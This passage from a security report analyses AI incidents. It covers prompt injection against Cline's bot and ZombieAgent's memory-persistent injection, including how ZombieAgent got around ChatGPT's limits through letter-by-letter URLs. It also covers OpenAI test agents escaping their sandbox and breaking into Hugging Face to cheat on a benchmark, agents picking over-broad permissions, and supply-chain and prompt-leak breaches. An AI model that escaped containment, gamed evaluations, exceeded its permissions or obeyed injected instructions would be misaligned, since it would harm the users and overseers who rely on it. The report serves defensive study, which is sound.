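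The failed nightly jobs are also consistent with an attack through the issue bot, since they showed a trace typical of Cacheract, a cache-poisoning tool that Khan himself had released. But Khan was cautious about the cause and called the bot only the most obvious way in. The scripts that the January issue pointed to have disappeared from GitHub, and the published evidence includes no record of the token leaving Cline's systems. The claim that someone stole the token through the bot is therefore an inference, but a strong one, because the timing, the copied title and the anonymous email all support it.

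It is less clear who published the release. Bargury's report attributes the release with high confidence to the account that opened the issue, but his working notes, published as *Claude Code transcript* (2026), leave open whether a third person had obtained the stolen token. Bargury thinks the culprit was a bug hunter giving a demonstration, because the same account had tested a repository that New Relic, a software company, had set up for such tests. The harmless payload also supports this.

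### ZombieAgent: instructions that stay in memory

Cline could remove its bot, but an injection can also persist in an assistant's memory. Radware's *ZombieAgent* describes such an attack on ChatGPT, which can store facts about a user in a long-term memory. When the victim shares a file with ChatGPT, hidden instructions in the file add two rules to that memory. The first is to look up an email from the attacker and follow its instructions every time the user sends a message. The second is to save any sensitive information the user mentions. Both rules still apply when the user starts a new chat.

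OpenAI had tried to prevent this. ChatGPT could not use its memory after it had used a connected service such as Gmail in the same chat, but Radware found that it could still use its memory first and the connected service afterward. ChatGPT also refused to add data to a web address, so Radware supplied a ready-made address for every letter and digit, and ChatGPT spelled out the secret by opening them one at a time.

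A related attack spread by email. ChatGPT collected addresses from the victim's inbox and passed them to the attacker's server, which sent the same malicious message to each one. Radware also showed that an attack could cause harm without leaking data, by altering a stored medical history so that ChatGPT gave dangerous advice. SecurityWeek's *‘ZombieAgent’ Attack Let Researchers Take Over ChatGPT* confirms that Radware reported the flaws on September 26, 2025, and that OpenAI fixed them on December 16.

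### Permissions, credentials and persistence

The assistants' permissions allowed more than their tasks required. Cline's bot had to read issues and reply to them. Removing its shell access and its ability to edit files, as Khan recommended, would have made the injected title nearly harmless. Gemini needed to create events, but not to put the contents of private meetings into an event that outsiders could open.

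Agents also tend to use more powerful tools and permissions than they need, even when nobody is attacking them. *When Lower Privileges Suffice* (2026) tested eleven models on tasks that they could complete with a weaker tool, and most used a stronger one in a noticeable share of cases. The rate stayed below 10% for the more careful models, such as Claude 4.6 Sonnet and GPT-5.2, but rose when a tool failed, because many agents then switched to a more powerful tool without trying another weak one. Anthropic has seen similar behaviour internally. When an upload to an internal drive failed, Claude tried to publish the report on a public code-sharing site, and when someone asked for read-only access to billing data, it chose a role with full control of the cloud account. An automatic check intervened both times. Administrators who give an agent a powerful tool as a fallback should therefore expect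 the agent to use it.

A list of a job's permissions can miss credentials that the job can reach indirectly. The Cline bot's job shared a cache with the release job, which made it dangerous even though its permissions looked restricted enough that a reviewer might have approved them. Cline had also required a maintainer to approve production releases, but this did not stop an intruder who could publish directly with the npm token. The company now publishes only through its automated pipeline, without a long-lived npm token that could be stolen, and its release jobs no longer use the shared cache.

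The harm from a late response depends on how long an attack's effects last. In the Cline case, closing the original hole was not enough. The token worked for eight more days, and OpenClaw stayed on a machine after the user had updated Cline. ZombieAgent's rules would have stayed in the memory until someone deleted them, and few users would think to look there.

None of these attackers needed the model's weights. Khan tested his injection with his own API key, and the person who attacked Cline needed only a free GitHub account. Cline could have applied RAND's rule about narrow permissions to its bot, but the weights of the bot's model were on another company's servers and were not involved in the theft.

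### Does human approval help?

Many agents ask the user before they act. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), OpenAI's Operator asks for confirmation before actions with real-world consequences, requires the user to watch on sensitive sites such as email, and declines some high-risk tasks. Claude Desktop, the app in the GitHub demonstration, asks before each tool call by default, but Invariant Labs notes that many users choose "Always Allow" and stop watching. People tend to pay less attention the more prompts they see, which Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls approval fatigue.

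*Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a test in which Anthropic had 1,053 paid testers use its coding agent and replaced one permission prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

Anthropic published these figures to justify replacing most prompts with an automatic check, so it had an interest in the result. The testers also worked in a test environment, not on their own code, and may have been more careless than usual. Their carelessness is a weaker explanation for the decline over a session, because the environment stayed the same throughout. Anthropic also reports that users of Claude Code approve 97% of prompts, but this is weaker evidence, since most commands are harmless and an attentive user would approve nearly all of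 them too. The same users reject 39% of the plans Claude proposes, so they seem to pay attention when there is a real decision to make.

Fatigue can't explain every bad approval. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 113 people without a software background supervise an assistant through a simulated day of 18 actions. Seven of the actions went beyond what the user had asked for, and participants who judged each action separately still approved 40% of these. Some of those approvals were probably not mistakes, since most participants let the assistant call the airport to confirm a flight, which many people would welcome. But about a third also let it read private messages or permanently delete an old timesheet.

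Yan had another group set rules in advance by choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for four kinds of action, such as spending money or deleting something. This group blocked fewer actions outside the task than the people who had no rules. They chose "ask" for 81% of the rules, and when the assistant asked about an action outside the task, they approved it two times out of three. Software that learns from past approvals could make matters worse. *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026), which draws on interviews with 18 software practitioners and a survey of 115, warns that repeated approval may reflect fatigue rather than a lasting preference.

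Approval prompts are often a poor safeguard. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging files and found that weak user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 cases the user had turned on automatic approval, and in 31 the prompt showed a command but not what it would do to the files. A request to run a setup script, for instance, looks routine, but the script can contain anything. Even a careful user may approve an attack without knowing it. The Hacker News describes a flaw in the coding tool Cursor that let injected text change hidden settings, so that an otherwise harmless command ran the attacker's code when the user approved it.

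Even if Gemini had asked the user to confirm a new calendar event on Saturday, she would have had little reason to refuse, because the problem lay in where the event's description came from. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) studied this type of failure with 80 volunteers. In one example, a user allows an agent to send an auditor only the totals of some invoices. An injected instruction makes the agent copy the full invoices into a file, and the agent then asks to send that file to the auditor. The recipient and the tool are both permitted, and the file name looks normal.

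With an ordinary prompt, the volunteers approved 55% of the unsafe requests. When the prompt also showed the user's original restriction and a full log of earlier steps, this fell to 32.5%. With a version that stated the consequence in one sentence, such as that the attachment came from the full invoices, it fell to 24%. The difference between the full log and the one-sentence version could be due to chance, so most of the improvement came from the added information. With that information, the median decision took twice as long as with an ordinary prompt, and people approved slightly fewer legitimate requests. The one-sentence version did no better than the log when the harm depended on a chain of several files.

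So approval helps when the prompt explains what will happen, but nobody will read 50 such prompts in a day. Anthropic instead has a classifier review each action and rarely interrupts the user. The classifier blocked 89% of the dangerous commands in the experiment with paid testers. In a separate test with attacks the company had not seen, none of 720 injection attempts succeeded against its newest models with the classifier on, but the attackers had tuned those attempts on an older Claude model. Willison agrees that this is better than constant prompts but points out that 11% of the dangerous commands still got through. He worries more about injections than accidents, since an attacker can keep trying until something works. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems.

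## Break-ins through supporting software: LiteLLM and Hugging Face

The attacks on Copilot, Gemini and Cline all began with a model following an attacker's instructions. Attackers can also break directly into the software around a model, such as the library that forwards requests or the server that reads uploaded datasets. Most of the flaws in these programs are familiar kinds, but exploiting them can cause serious damage because the programs hold keys to many other systems.

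### What an AI gateway holds

A company that uses models from several providers needs an API key from each, and each provider may expect requests in a different format. An AI gateway lets the company's programs send every request in one format. The gateway translates each request for the provider, attaches the right key and passes it on. LiteLLM is an open-source gateway written in Python. Comparitech's *LiteLLM supply chain attack compromises thousands* puts its downloads at about 97 million a month.

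The gateway must be able to read the keys to attach them. Companies often keep them in environment variables, which are settings that a program receives when it starts and any code running inside it can read. The same machine may also hold passwords for databases and cloud accounts, and every prompt passes through it. An attacker who runs code there can take credentials for many services at once without finding a flaw in any of those services.

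### How the tampered package reached users

On March 24, 2026, an attacker published two tampered versions of LiteLLM, 1.82.7 and 1.82.8, on PyPI, the registry from which programmers download Python packages. LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) states that the attack probably started with Trivy, a security scanner used in LiteLLM's release process. Attackers had compromised Trivy earlier, which Willison thinks likely gave them LiteLLM's PyPI credentials.

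The attacker uploaded the packages directly to PyPI, bypassing LiteLLM's release process, much as the intruder at Cline did with a stolen npm token. The source code on GitHub stayed clean, so reviewing it would not have revealed the attack.

In version 1.82.7, the malicious code was in the file that runs the gateway. Version 1.82.8 added a file that Python executes every time it starts. NHS Digital, the technology body of England's health service, warned that any Python program on an affected machine would therefore set off the malware, even one that never used LiteLLM. The malware could also survive a restart.

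The malware searched for environment variables, cloud credentials, database passwords and the keys that administrators use to log in to servers. Willison also lists cryptocurrency wallets and command histories among its targets. The malware encrypted what it found and sent it to a web domain that looked like one of LiteLLM's.

The attackers' own mistake exposed the malware. According to the security company Integrity360, the startup file in version 1.82.8 launched more and more copies of itself until it crashed a machine at FutureSearch, whose researchers found the malware at 11:48 UTC, less than an hour after that version appeared. FutureSearch's *litellm 1.82.8 Supply Chain Attack on PyPI (March 2026)* (2026) reports that hundreds of bots flooded the discussion of the public GitHub report with spam, and that someone using the LiteLLM owner's account closed the report as "not planned".

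Accounts differ on how long the packages were available. LiteLLM says they were up for about 40 minutes from 10:39 UTC, while NHS Digital says PyPI quarantined them at 13:38, about three hours after they appeared. The longer figure is more plausible, because 40 minutes would have ended at 11:19, before FutureSearch discovered anything. LiteLLM itself tells users to check anything they installed up to 16:00.

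Comparitech reports that the attackers are believed to have stolen around 500,000 credentials. The number of victims is hard to estimate. At 97 million downloads a month, the package averages about 400,000 downloads every three hours, but many of those would have been for older versions, and automated systems often download the same package repeatedly.

Users were safe if they had pinned LiteLLM, or set their software to install one exact version of it. LiteLLM's official Docker image, a ready-made package for running the gateway as a server, pinned its version, so it was unaffected. But some users who had never chosen LiteLLM received a tampered version because other tools, including agent frameworks, install it as a component.

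Security companies attribute the attack to a group called TeamPCP. LiteLLM did not name an attacker or give a CVE number in its statement. OSV, a public database of flaws in open-source software, lists the attack as PYSEC-2026-2.

LiteLLM replaced its maintainers' credentials and hired Google's Mandiant team to investigate. It compared every release from 1.78.0 to 1.82.6 with its source code and found them clean. On March 30 it published version 1.83.0 through a new release process with isolated environments, and it now signs its Docker images so users can check where they came from.

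### The breach at Mercor

Mercor supplies training data to AI companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, and pays outside experts to help produce it. The company confirmed a breach, according to *Mercor, a $10 billion AI startup that works with companies including OpenAI* (Nolan, 2026). The SANS Internet Storm Center (2026), which tracks security threats, reports that Mercor was the first organisation to acknowledge publicly that the LiteLLM attack had led to a break-in on its systems.

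Mercor's *Notice of Data Breach* (2026), a June 25 letter to its experts, confirms that the malware in LiteLLM gave an intruder access to some of Mercor's systems between March 24 and 30, and that the intruder downloaded data that included personal information. The letter wrongly calls LiteLLM a "code scanning tool"; Mercor may have confused it with Trivy.

The intruder had access for almost a week, although PyPI had removed the packages on the first day. Stolen credentials probably explain this, since they work until someone revokes them. Mercor writes that it "quickly detected and blocked the activity", which is hard to accept given its own dates. The attack on LiteLLM was public knowledge on March 24, and anyone who had installed a tampered version needed to replace every password and key on the machine.

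The widely reported figure of 4 terabytes comes from the hacking gang Lapsus$, which claimed to have the data. The Storm Center's summary of the claim includes 939 gigabytes of source code, but The Record reported that the gang claimed only hundreds of gigabytes in total. *AI Startup Mercor, Which Works With Open AI and Anthropic, Confirms Data* (Alger, 2026) lists Slack information, internal tickets and videos of contractors talking to Mercor's AI systems among the material on a leak site. Mercor has confirmed the theft, the dates and the route, but its letter gives no total, so the only figures for the size come from the gang. It is also unclear how Lapsus$ got the data if TeamPCP carried out the attack on LiteLLM.

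None of these lists includes model weights. The AI companies may still have lost something valuable, because data that a supplier prepares for training can show what a developer is trying to teach its models. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues recommend that developers compartmentalize such know-how, but a developer cannot easily enforce this in a supplier's Slack. Outsiders also reportedly used Mercor data to gain access to Claude Mythos, a restricted Anthropic model (covered in a later section).

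### Hugging Face: a break-in by OpenAI's agents

Hugging Face runs the best-known website for sharing AI models and datasets. The company's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on July 16, reported that an autonomous AI agent had broken into part of its production systems. Hugging Face did not yet know which model had powered the agent.

Five days later, OpenAI (2026) announced that its own AI agents were behind the break-in. It had been testing two models, GPT-5.6 Sol and an internal research prototype, on ExploitGym, a benchmark of how well models find and exploit software flaws. To measure their full ability, OpenAI had turned off the classifiers that normally block dangerous requests and reduced the models' refusals. The agents got out of the isolated test environment through a flaw in its supporting software. They then worked out that Hugging Face might host the solutions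 to the test and went looking for them.

Hugging Face reached the same conclusion about the motive, describing the whole intrusion as an attempt to cheat on the evaluation. This description comes from the summary of the company's July 27 technical timeline, *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026). The security expert Bruce Schneier reprinted the summary in *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026).

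### Two flaws in dataset processing

When a user uploads a dataset, Hugging Face's servers read its configuration file and load some of the data, for example to show the first rows on the website. Anyone with an account can therefore give a production server a file to process. According to the technical report OpenAI published in August, one of the agents found 14 users' credentials in a public dataset, so the agents did not need to open accounts.

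The agents used two flaws in this process. The first allowed a dataset to refer to files on the server itself, and the server returned their contents as if they were data. This revealed the server's environment variables, which contained passwords and keys. The second was that the server treated part of the configuration as a template, a text with gaps that a program fills in, and ran code that the agents had put there.

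Hugging Face's first disclosure said both flaws allowed code execution, but the later timeline corrects this and says the first flaw only returned files. That flaw was still serious because the files contained credentials. The security company Delinea analysed the timeline in *Every credential was a read* (2026) and considers the file-reading flaw more instructive, because such a bug exposes every secret the affected program can read.

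Hugging Face's list of allowed web addresses stopped the agents' earlier attempts to make the server fetch material from elsewhere. But the list covered only network requests, not the server's reads from its own disk. Copilot's list of allowed image domains had a similar gap because it restricted the browser but not the servers behind it.

### From one server to several clusters

Hugging Face runs its services on clusters, which are groups of machines that share work. Once the agents could run code on one worker, a program that processes datasets, they took control of the machine it ran on and began to read the credentials stored in the cluster. A single read of one store returned all 136 keys in it. Hugging Face traces everything the agents did afterwards to that read.

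Two of the keys were especially useful. The agents used one to add their own devices to the company's private network 181 times. The other belonged to a broker, a program that gives access to the clusters. Hugging Face had set up the broker with one shared credential that had full administrator rights on every cluster. The agents became administrators of two clusters within a second and then reached most of the others. They also obtained a signing key, which let them issue valid identity tokens.

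OpenAI's report counts the clusters more cautiously, describing administrator-level access to one connected cluster and new programs that the agents started in two others. It also gives details that Hugging Face's first disclosure lacked. The agents ran code on 41 production workers and downloaded four private code repositories. In under 13 hours, they went from running code on one worker to controlling machines in several clusters.

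Delinea divides the break-in into twelve steps. In ten, the agents read or used something stored where they could already access it, and in the other two they created new tokens from credentials they already had. No step required them to defeat a login check. Delinea sells credential management software, so it has a commercial interest in this interpretation, but Hugging Face itself admitted misconfiguring the broker.

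The agents worked from a machine at the cloud company Modal, where they had broken into an application that one of Modal's customers had left open without a login. Hugging Face recovered logs from that machine and matched them with its own records. Hugging Face's *Anatomy of a frontier-lab agent intrusion*, an interactive replay, puts the total at 17,613 actions. noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* breaks them down by day:

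| Date in July 2026 | Recovered actions | Main activity |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | 3,779 | Leaving the test environment and setting up remote control |
| 10 | 1,135 | Reconnaissance |
| 11 | 7,677 | Spreading through clusters and the network |
| 12 | 3,892 | Internal network and source code |
| 13 | 1,130 | Removing data, keeping access and cleaning up |

Much of the activity on the first two days took place outside Hugging Face. The agents spent about two and a half days inside its systems, mostly over a weekend.

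The number of actions is a better measure of the effort behind the attack than of its sophistication. Delinea points out that a person could have exploited the same mistakes, each of which is common. The hard part was finding a sequence that connected them across systems belonging to different teams. An agent can try thousands of dead ends without boredom or hourly pay, so a company can no longer rely on attackers failing to connect its small mistakes.

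### What the agents took and what they left alone

Hugging Face found that the agents accessed no customer content except five datasets, whose names and files suggested a link to ExploitGym or CyberGym, a related benchmark. The agents also read some operational records of search queries. They opened one internal database but did not change it, and the network logs showed no bulk copying from it.

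Hugging Face and OpenAI give different accounts of how the agents used forged identity tokens. According to Delinea's summary of the timeline, Hugging Face saw the agents use the tokens only to read their own private datasets. OpenAI's later report describes an agent that used a forged token to download a private 731-megabyte CyberGym file from a user's account. The file fits the agents' known goal, so it does not suggest a wider theft, but it shows that the first reconstruction was incomplete.

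Hugging Face found no evidence that the agents had altered public models, datasets or Spaces, which are small applications that users host on the site. It also checked its published software packages and found them clean. These results matter beyond the company because people download models from Hugging Face and run them on their own machines. An intruder who could replace the weights of a popular model might affect everyone who downloads it. Even though an open-weight model's weights are public, controlling them still means preventing unauthorised changes.

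The agents changed one private code repository and proposed a modification to it, which set off an automated job. Someone closed the proposal before it became part of any release. The damage stayed small largely because the agents were looking for the answers to a test. A criminal who used the same weaknesses to gain administrator rights could have looked for customers' private models or planted malicious code.

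### Detection and the models that refused to help

Hugging Face uses a language model to sort through its security alerts, and this system connected the signals that revealed the break-in. According to Delinea, the company admitted that the system had failed to escalate the alert. Hugging Face has since changed its alerting so that a serious warning reaches staff within minutes on any day of the week.

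It also closed both flaws, rebuilt the affected machines, replaced the stolen credentials and tightened the rules on which programs may run in its clusters. Workers can no longer reach the service that handed out the credentials of the underlying machine. The company advised all users to replace their access tokens, although it had found no sign that most of them were affected.

Hugging Face's staff then had to analyze more than 17,000 logged events. They first sent the logs to leading commercial models through their APIs, but the providers' safety filters blocked the requests because they contained real attack commands. The staff switched to GLM 5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, and ran it on Hugging Face's own machines. With its help they reconstructed the attack and decoded most of the encrypted commands. Hugging Face says this took hours instead of the usual days.

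Running the model locally also kept the logs, and the stolen credentials in them, inside Hugging Face. Using a hosted model would have put another copy on a provider's servers. The next section covers what can happen to prompts there.

Hugging Face's business depends on open-weight models, so it has an interest in giving this account. But the account is plausible, because a filter that checks only the text of a request has little basis for distinguishing an investigator from an attacker. The company says it is not arguing against safeguards on hosted models, but it advises defenders to choose and test a model they can run themselves before they need one. Providers can also give known defenders a less restricted version of a hosted model, and OpenAI has since admitted Hugging Face to such a programme. That works only if the provider approves the defender in time, whereas GLM 5.2 was available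 immediately.

### What OpenAI's control of the weights achieved

OpenAI held the weights of both models throughout the incident, and no outsider stole them or gained access to the prototype. The agents caused the harm while working on a task OpenAI had given them, so limiting who could copy the weights would not have prevented it. OpenAI needed a test environment the agents could not leave and staff who recognised the warning signs.

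There were several warning signs before the breach. The Straits Times' *OpenAI’s rogue agents probed Hugging Face for weaknesses two months before major*, a Reuters story, reports that an independent researcher found traces of OpenAI's agents testing Hugging Face's servers as early as May 13, using two hijacked accounts. There is no evidence that they got in then. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes a security alert on June 27, after which the staff on duty let the evaluation continue. On July 5 OpenAI discovered that agents had taken over a service in its research environment. It blocked the routes they had used and resumed the cybersecurity tests two days later.

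On July 17, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as an ordinary customer to ask whether the break-in had affected OpenAI's data. It did not connect its own agents with the break-in until July 20, a week after the intrusion ended. Schneier asks why prosecutors have not charged OpenAI under the US law against computer intrusion, and compares the case with the Morris worm of 1988, an experiment that spread out of control. The comparison is imperfect because Robert Morris deliberately released his program onto the internet, while OpenAI meant to keep its agents off it.

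Control of the weights became useful once OpenAI knew what had happened, because it could withdraw the model, which would have been impossible if it had published the weights. By July 23 it had shut down the running copies it knew of in the prototype's model family and restricted access to the weights. On July 25 it stopped all use and further training of the prototype. It then moved the weights to restricted storage, deleted the copies in their original locations and began changing their encryption keys.

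The incident also shows how a failure of system-level security can bring an intruder close to the weights. On July 19, agents from another internal model gained administrator rights over a cluster in OpenAI's research environment and obtained tokens for a service that stores secrets. A human intruder with the same access might have searched for weights.

### Flaws in model servers

The software that runs a model is an even more direct route to the weights, because it has to load them. In 2024 the security company Wiz disclosed a flaw in Ollama, a popular program for running open-weight models, that let a malicious model source write files on the server and eventually run code there (CVE-2024-37032). In 2025 the maintainers of vLLM, which many companies use to serve models to large numbers of users, fixed a flaw with the maximum severity score of 10 (CVE-2025-32444). Anyone who could reach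 certain network ports could use it to run code, but only on installations that used an add-on called Mooncake.

The clearest example of software flaws that could undermine weight control is a chain of three in NVIDIA's Triton Inference Server, which Wiz disclosed in August 2025. The first made the server reveal the name of a private area of memory in an error message. An attacker without an account could use that name to read and change data there, and then take over the server (CVE-2025-23319, CVE-2025-23320 and CVE-2025-23334). Wiz said attackers could steal models, expose users' data and manipulate answers. NVIDIA released a fix when Wiz published its findings.

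On a server like this, one software update protects both the weights and the prompts. Encrypting the weights on disk would not have been enough, because the server has to decrypt them to use them. Confidential computing would not necessarily help either, because an attacker who takes over the model server is already inside the protected hardware.

Limiting how fast data can leave the machine, one of the measures at RAND's fourth security level, would protect the weights better than it would protect users' data. At one megabyte per second, a terabyte of weights would take more than eleven days to copy, which gives the provider time to notice. A prompt containing a confidential email is a few kilobytes and would take less than a second.

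## Prompts leaked by hosting providers: the Dragos canary study

A provider can easily miss the theft of a prompt, and customers cannot see the provider's logs, so they mostly have to trust what providers promise about their data. In *Three breaches, endless leaks* (2026), HD Moore, chief research officer at the security company Dragos, describes how his team tested those promises from outside by putting fake secrets into two million prompts. The team found three breached providers, other thefts of prompts, and privacy settings that providers ignored.

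### Who can read a prompt on its way

Many customers reach models through a router such as OpenRouter, which offers hundreds of models through one API and passes each request to an inference provider, a company that runs models for customers. Several providers may offer the same open-weight model. A provider can also be a reseller, which forwards the request to another company. For example, the US company Atlas Cloud sold access to models from the Chinese developer MiniMax. A customer's request could go from OpenRouter to Atlas Cloud and then to a data centre that MiniMax used in Singapore.

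Each of these companies decrypts the request before passing it on, so the router, the reseller and the host can all read the full prompt and answer. The next section covers what outsiders can learn from the encrypted traffic between them.

Routers can also change the messages they pass on. Help Net Security's *Command integrity breaks in the LLM routing layer* (2026) describes a study of 28 paid and 400 free routers, in which one paid and eight free routers inserted malicious code into tool calls. An agent's software would then have run that code. In one case the changes began only after 50 normal requests, so a short trial would not have revealed them. Seventeen of the free routers used cloud credentials that the researchers had planted. Customers usually choose only the first router and cannot see which companies come after it.

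### A different secret in every prompt

Moore's team sent its prompts to widely used AI services from July to November 2026. Each prompt contained a unique web link and a set of canary credentials, which are fake secrets made to reveal that someone has used them. The most useful were keys for Amazon's cloud service, AWS. The keys worked, but they opened empty accounts that recorded every action.

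Dragos put each secret in only one request to one provider, so any use of a secret meant that someone had read that prompt. KBY Technologies' *Dragos Canary Prompts Found Theft at Three AI Providers* (2026), which quotes Moore's post at length, reports that Dragos could link each use to the exact prompt, model, router and privacy setting.

The team also mapped the companies that handled its requests. Each request contained the address of an image on Dragos's server, and any system that fetched the image revealed its own network address. Dragos also made some requests slightly faulty on purpose to trigger error messages. Each router wraps the error it receives from the next company in its own message, so the final error showed the chain of companies. Moore compares this to traceroute, a program that lists the machines between two points on the internet. Dragos traced about 2,000 routes, several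 hundred of which included a system it could not identify.

### Attackers inside three hosting providers

Dragos found signs that attackers were stealing data from at least three hosting providers, none of which knew until Dragos told them. The earliest theft dates from mid-July. In the largest, attackers took every request that Dragos sent to one provider during a few short periods in late October, and those requests contained about 200 AWS keys. The provider was handling real customers' requests at the same time, and Cybernews' *AI routers are leaking your passwords. Here's the proof* reports that the attackers almost certainly copied those too.

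The attackers tried some of the keys within hours. They searched the AWS accounts for files and passwords, tried to switch on Amazon's hosted AI models, and tried to add their own users to keep their access. In total, they made tens of thousands of requests to AWS. Secrets from two of the providers appeared on the same rented server almost immediately, so the same attacker had probably broken into both.

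Some of the stolen keys came from requests that the provider had rejected before any model ran. Moore concludes that the attacker was copying requests where they entered the provider's system. Zero data retention (ZDR) is a promise not to store prompts and answers after serving a request. If Moore is right, ZDR could not have protected these requests, because the attacker copied them before the provider had to decide whether to keep them. In the other two breaches, the attackers took some requests that Dragos had marked for ZDR.

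### Resellers who kept what they received

Dragos's second finding was that some sellers on an inference marketplace collected customers' prompts without a break-in, by turning on request logging, a standard function. Sellers on such a marketplace offer to answer requests for a model, and each request goes to the seller with the lowest price. According to UA.News' *Study finds secret leaks in AI service chains*, which summarizes Ars Technica's report on the study, the researchers sent identical requests for the same model through different resellers and watched which routes led to someone using the secrets in them.

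The sellers Dragos traced seemed to be individuals on home internet connections, who opened the links and tried the passwords by hand. One, using a Mac in France, typed passwords from two prompts into the login of a Dragos test server.

Dragos does not name the marketplace. It found a router that was secretly forwarding some of its traffic there, so a customer could also end up using the marketplace without choosing it. The router's operator told Dragos that it had stopped forwarding the traffic.

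### MiniMax and the requests it should not have kept

The third finding is that some providers did not follow their customers' privacy settings. Moore's post describes a Chinese AI developer without naming it, but he later told Reuters that it was MiniMax (*Data from Chinese AI firm MiniMax accessed by unidentified parties, researcher says*, Reuters story carried by The Standard).

MiniMax's systems opened the secret links in more than half of the prompts that Dragos sent to its models between July and October. Among MiniMax requests marked ZDR or "no data collection", the share was about two-thirds. The systems typically opened the links two or three days later, from an internet connection in Singapore. In one case, someone posted a link in a chat on Feishu, a Chinese workplace app, 24 days after Dragos sent the prompt. Within two minutes, three computers and three phones in Beijing and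 Shanghai opened it.

On November 24, MiniMax explained that its security system had extracted links from some requests that other providers forwarded, stored them in logs and opened some of them to check for threats. The company said it had not kept full conversations and had found no sign, in the requests it checked, that prompts or answers had reached third parties. It has deleted the stored links and turned the system off for the forwarding routes it has confirmed.

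This explains much of what Dragos saw. A security log with complete links would have been enough for someone to post the link on Feishu, so the post doesn't show that the full prompt was stored. KBY Technologies concludes that it must have been, because Dragos had told the provider only the first eight characters of the link. Either way, MiniMax or someone with access to its data still had the link after 24 days, which is hard to reconcile with zero retention. A link can also be as sensitive as the text around it, since anyone who has a private sharing link can often open the file.

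MiniMax's statement did not mention the Feishu chat or address attempts to download private code repositories that Dragos had mentioned in its prompts. Those attempts came after the link-opening seemed to stop on October 22, and it is unclear who made them or whether they obtained any code.

### What zero data retention covers

OpenRouter defines zero data retention (ZDR) as no routine storage of prompts or responses after processing, which still allows some retention. Providers may hold repeated parts of prompts in a temporary memory cache, and OpenRouter may keep material that its screening flags as possible child sexual abuse. The policy does not cover tools the customer turns on, such as web search, because other companies may run them under their own rules.

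Google requires a further exception for its models on Vertex, its cloud service. Since October 18, 2026, it may keep prompts for up to 90 days if its safety classifiers flag them. On OpenRouter, this exception applies by default to ordinary accounts, even when the customer enforces ZDR, but not to enterprise accounts. A later section covers attempts to monitor for misuse without giving up ZDR.

The setting restricts the router to providers that have promised not to store the request, but it does not make storage technically impossible. It also may not control a company further along the route; as Moore puts it, "a privacy flag only binds the first hop". Customers can also easily pick the wrong setting, because opting out of training excludes providers that train on prompts but not those that only store them.

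### How the companies responded

OpenRouter says in *Data Processing Incidents on Inference Providers* (November 22, 2026) that the research showed no breach of its own systems. It removed three providers and withdrew ZDR status from 125 endpoints, some only as a precaution. An endpoint is one provider's access point for one model. OpenRouter also notified customers who might have been affected, and it is adapting Dragos's method to run such tests continuously. Continuous testing is an improvement because the company had previously relied heavily on what providers said about their data policies.

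OpenRouter did not name the three providers. ENTER.CO's *OpenRouter expulsa a tres proveedores de IA por filtrar prompts* identifies them as Together AI, Phala and Novita. Miller (2026), in *How to hunt for Backdoors in Private Inference*, gives a different list, apparently Atlas Cloud, GMI Cloud and Phala. OpenRouter has not confirmed either list, and neither it nor Dragos has said whether the removed providers are the three that attackers broke into.

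Four companies have explained what went wrong on their side:

| Provider | What happened | Requests involved |
|---|---|---|
| Together AI | A coding agent published a credential for a private store of prompt samples | Samples mainly from June 24 and July 4, 8 and 14 |
| Phala | An attacker took over a server | Requests for a DeepSeek model on October 21 and 22, possibly until November 8 |
| Novita | A routing mistake sent requests to MiniMax's own API | Some requests for MiniMax models from May 28 to November 11 |
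| Atlas Cloud | It forwarded requests to MiniMax, after which someone opened links in them | Requests for three MiniMax models |

Together AI's *Security event* (2026) confirms that the leak affected some prompts sent to its service in June and July. Faisal's *Together AI Says Its Own Coding Agent Leaked Customer Prompts* (2026) reports that the company had collected the samples for software testing and kept them in a private repository on Hugging Face. An AI coding agent then put a credential for that repository into public code on GitHub, and an intruder used it to download the samples. The credential would have exposed no prompts if Together AI had not kept the samples.

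The samples contained five of the researchers' decoys, which supports Dragos's claim that its method detects real leaks. Atlas Cloud also agreed with Dragos that the links were opened after the prompts had reached MiniMax. Atlas Cloud had chosen MiniMax's data centres in Singapore so that its customers' data would not be processed in China. It has stopped forwarding requests to MiniMax and has told customers to treat any secret they sent to the three models as exposed.

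### How much the study can show

Dragos could detect a theft only if someone used one of its secrets. A thief who wanted source code or business plans might never try an AWS key, and a careful one might suspect a trap. The number of breaches Dragos found is therefore a minimum.

The study can also overstate some problems, because opening a link is weaker evidence than using a password. Automatic security scanners open links, and a host may have to fetch an image to answer a question about it, but no host needs to log in with a customer's AWS key to run a model. So the evidence for the breaches and the dishonest sellers is stronger than the evidence from opened links alone, although MiniMax has since admitted storing links from ZDR requests.

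The results are also limited evidence of how common such leaks are. Dragos concentrated on routers and the hosts behind them, many of which compete on price, so three breaches in that group can't establish a rate for the whole industry. The results are even more limited as evidence about companies such as OpenAI or Anthropic that sell access to their own models directly. *Data processing incidents at the inference providers behind OpenRouter* (2026) notes that large US providers also came back to fetch links after a request, so Dragos did see unexplained activity there. The paper still describes going directly to a first-tier provider as the way to use a hosted service with the least exposure, but warns that data can leak through a breach or a data-sharing agreement.

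### Open weights and privacy

Publishing a model's weights can protect its users' prompts from its developer. Moore told Reuters that links were opened only when requests went to MiniMax's cloud, not when other companies ran MiniMax's models themselves. A company that has a copy of the weights can answer requests without sending anything to MiniMax. If MiniMax had kept the weights secret, customers would have had to use MiniMax's service or a host it had licensed.

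But publishing the weights also lets any company host the model, including one with poor security, and customers may not know which company is running it. Customers who used a MiniMax model through Novita might reasonably have expected their prompts to stay with Novita, but for more than five months a routing mistake sent some of those prompts to MiniMax.

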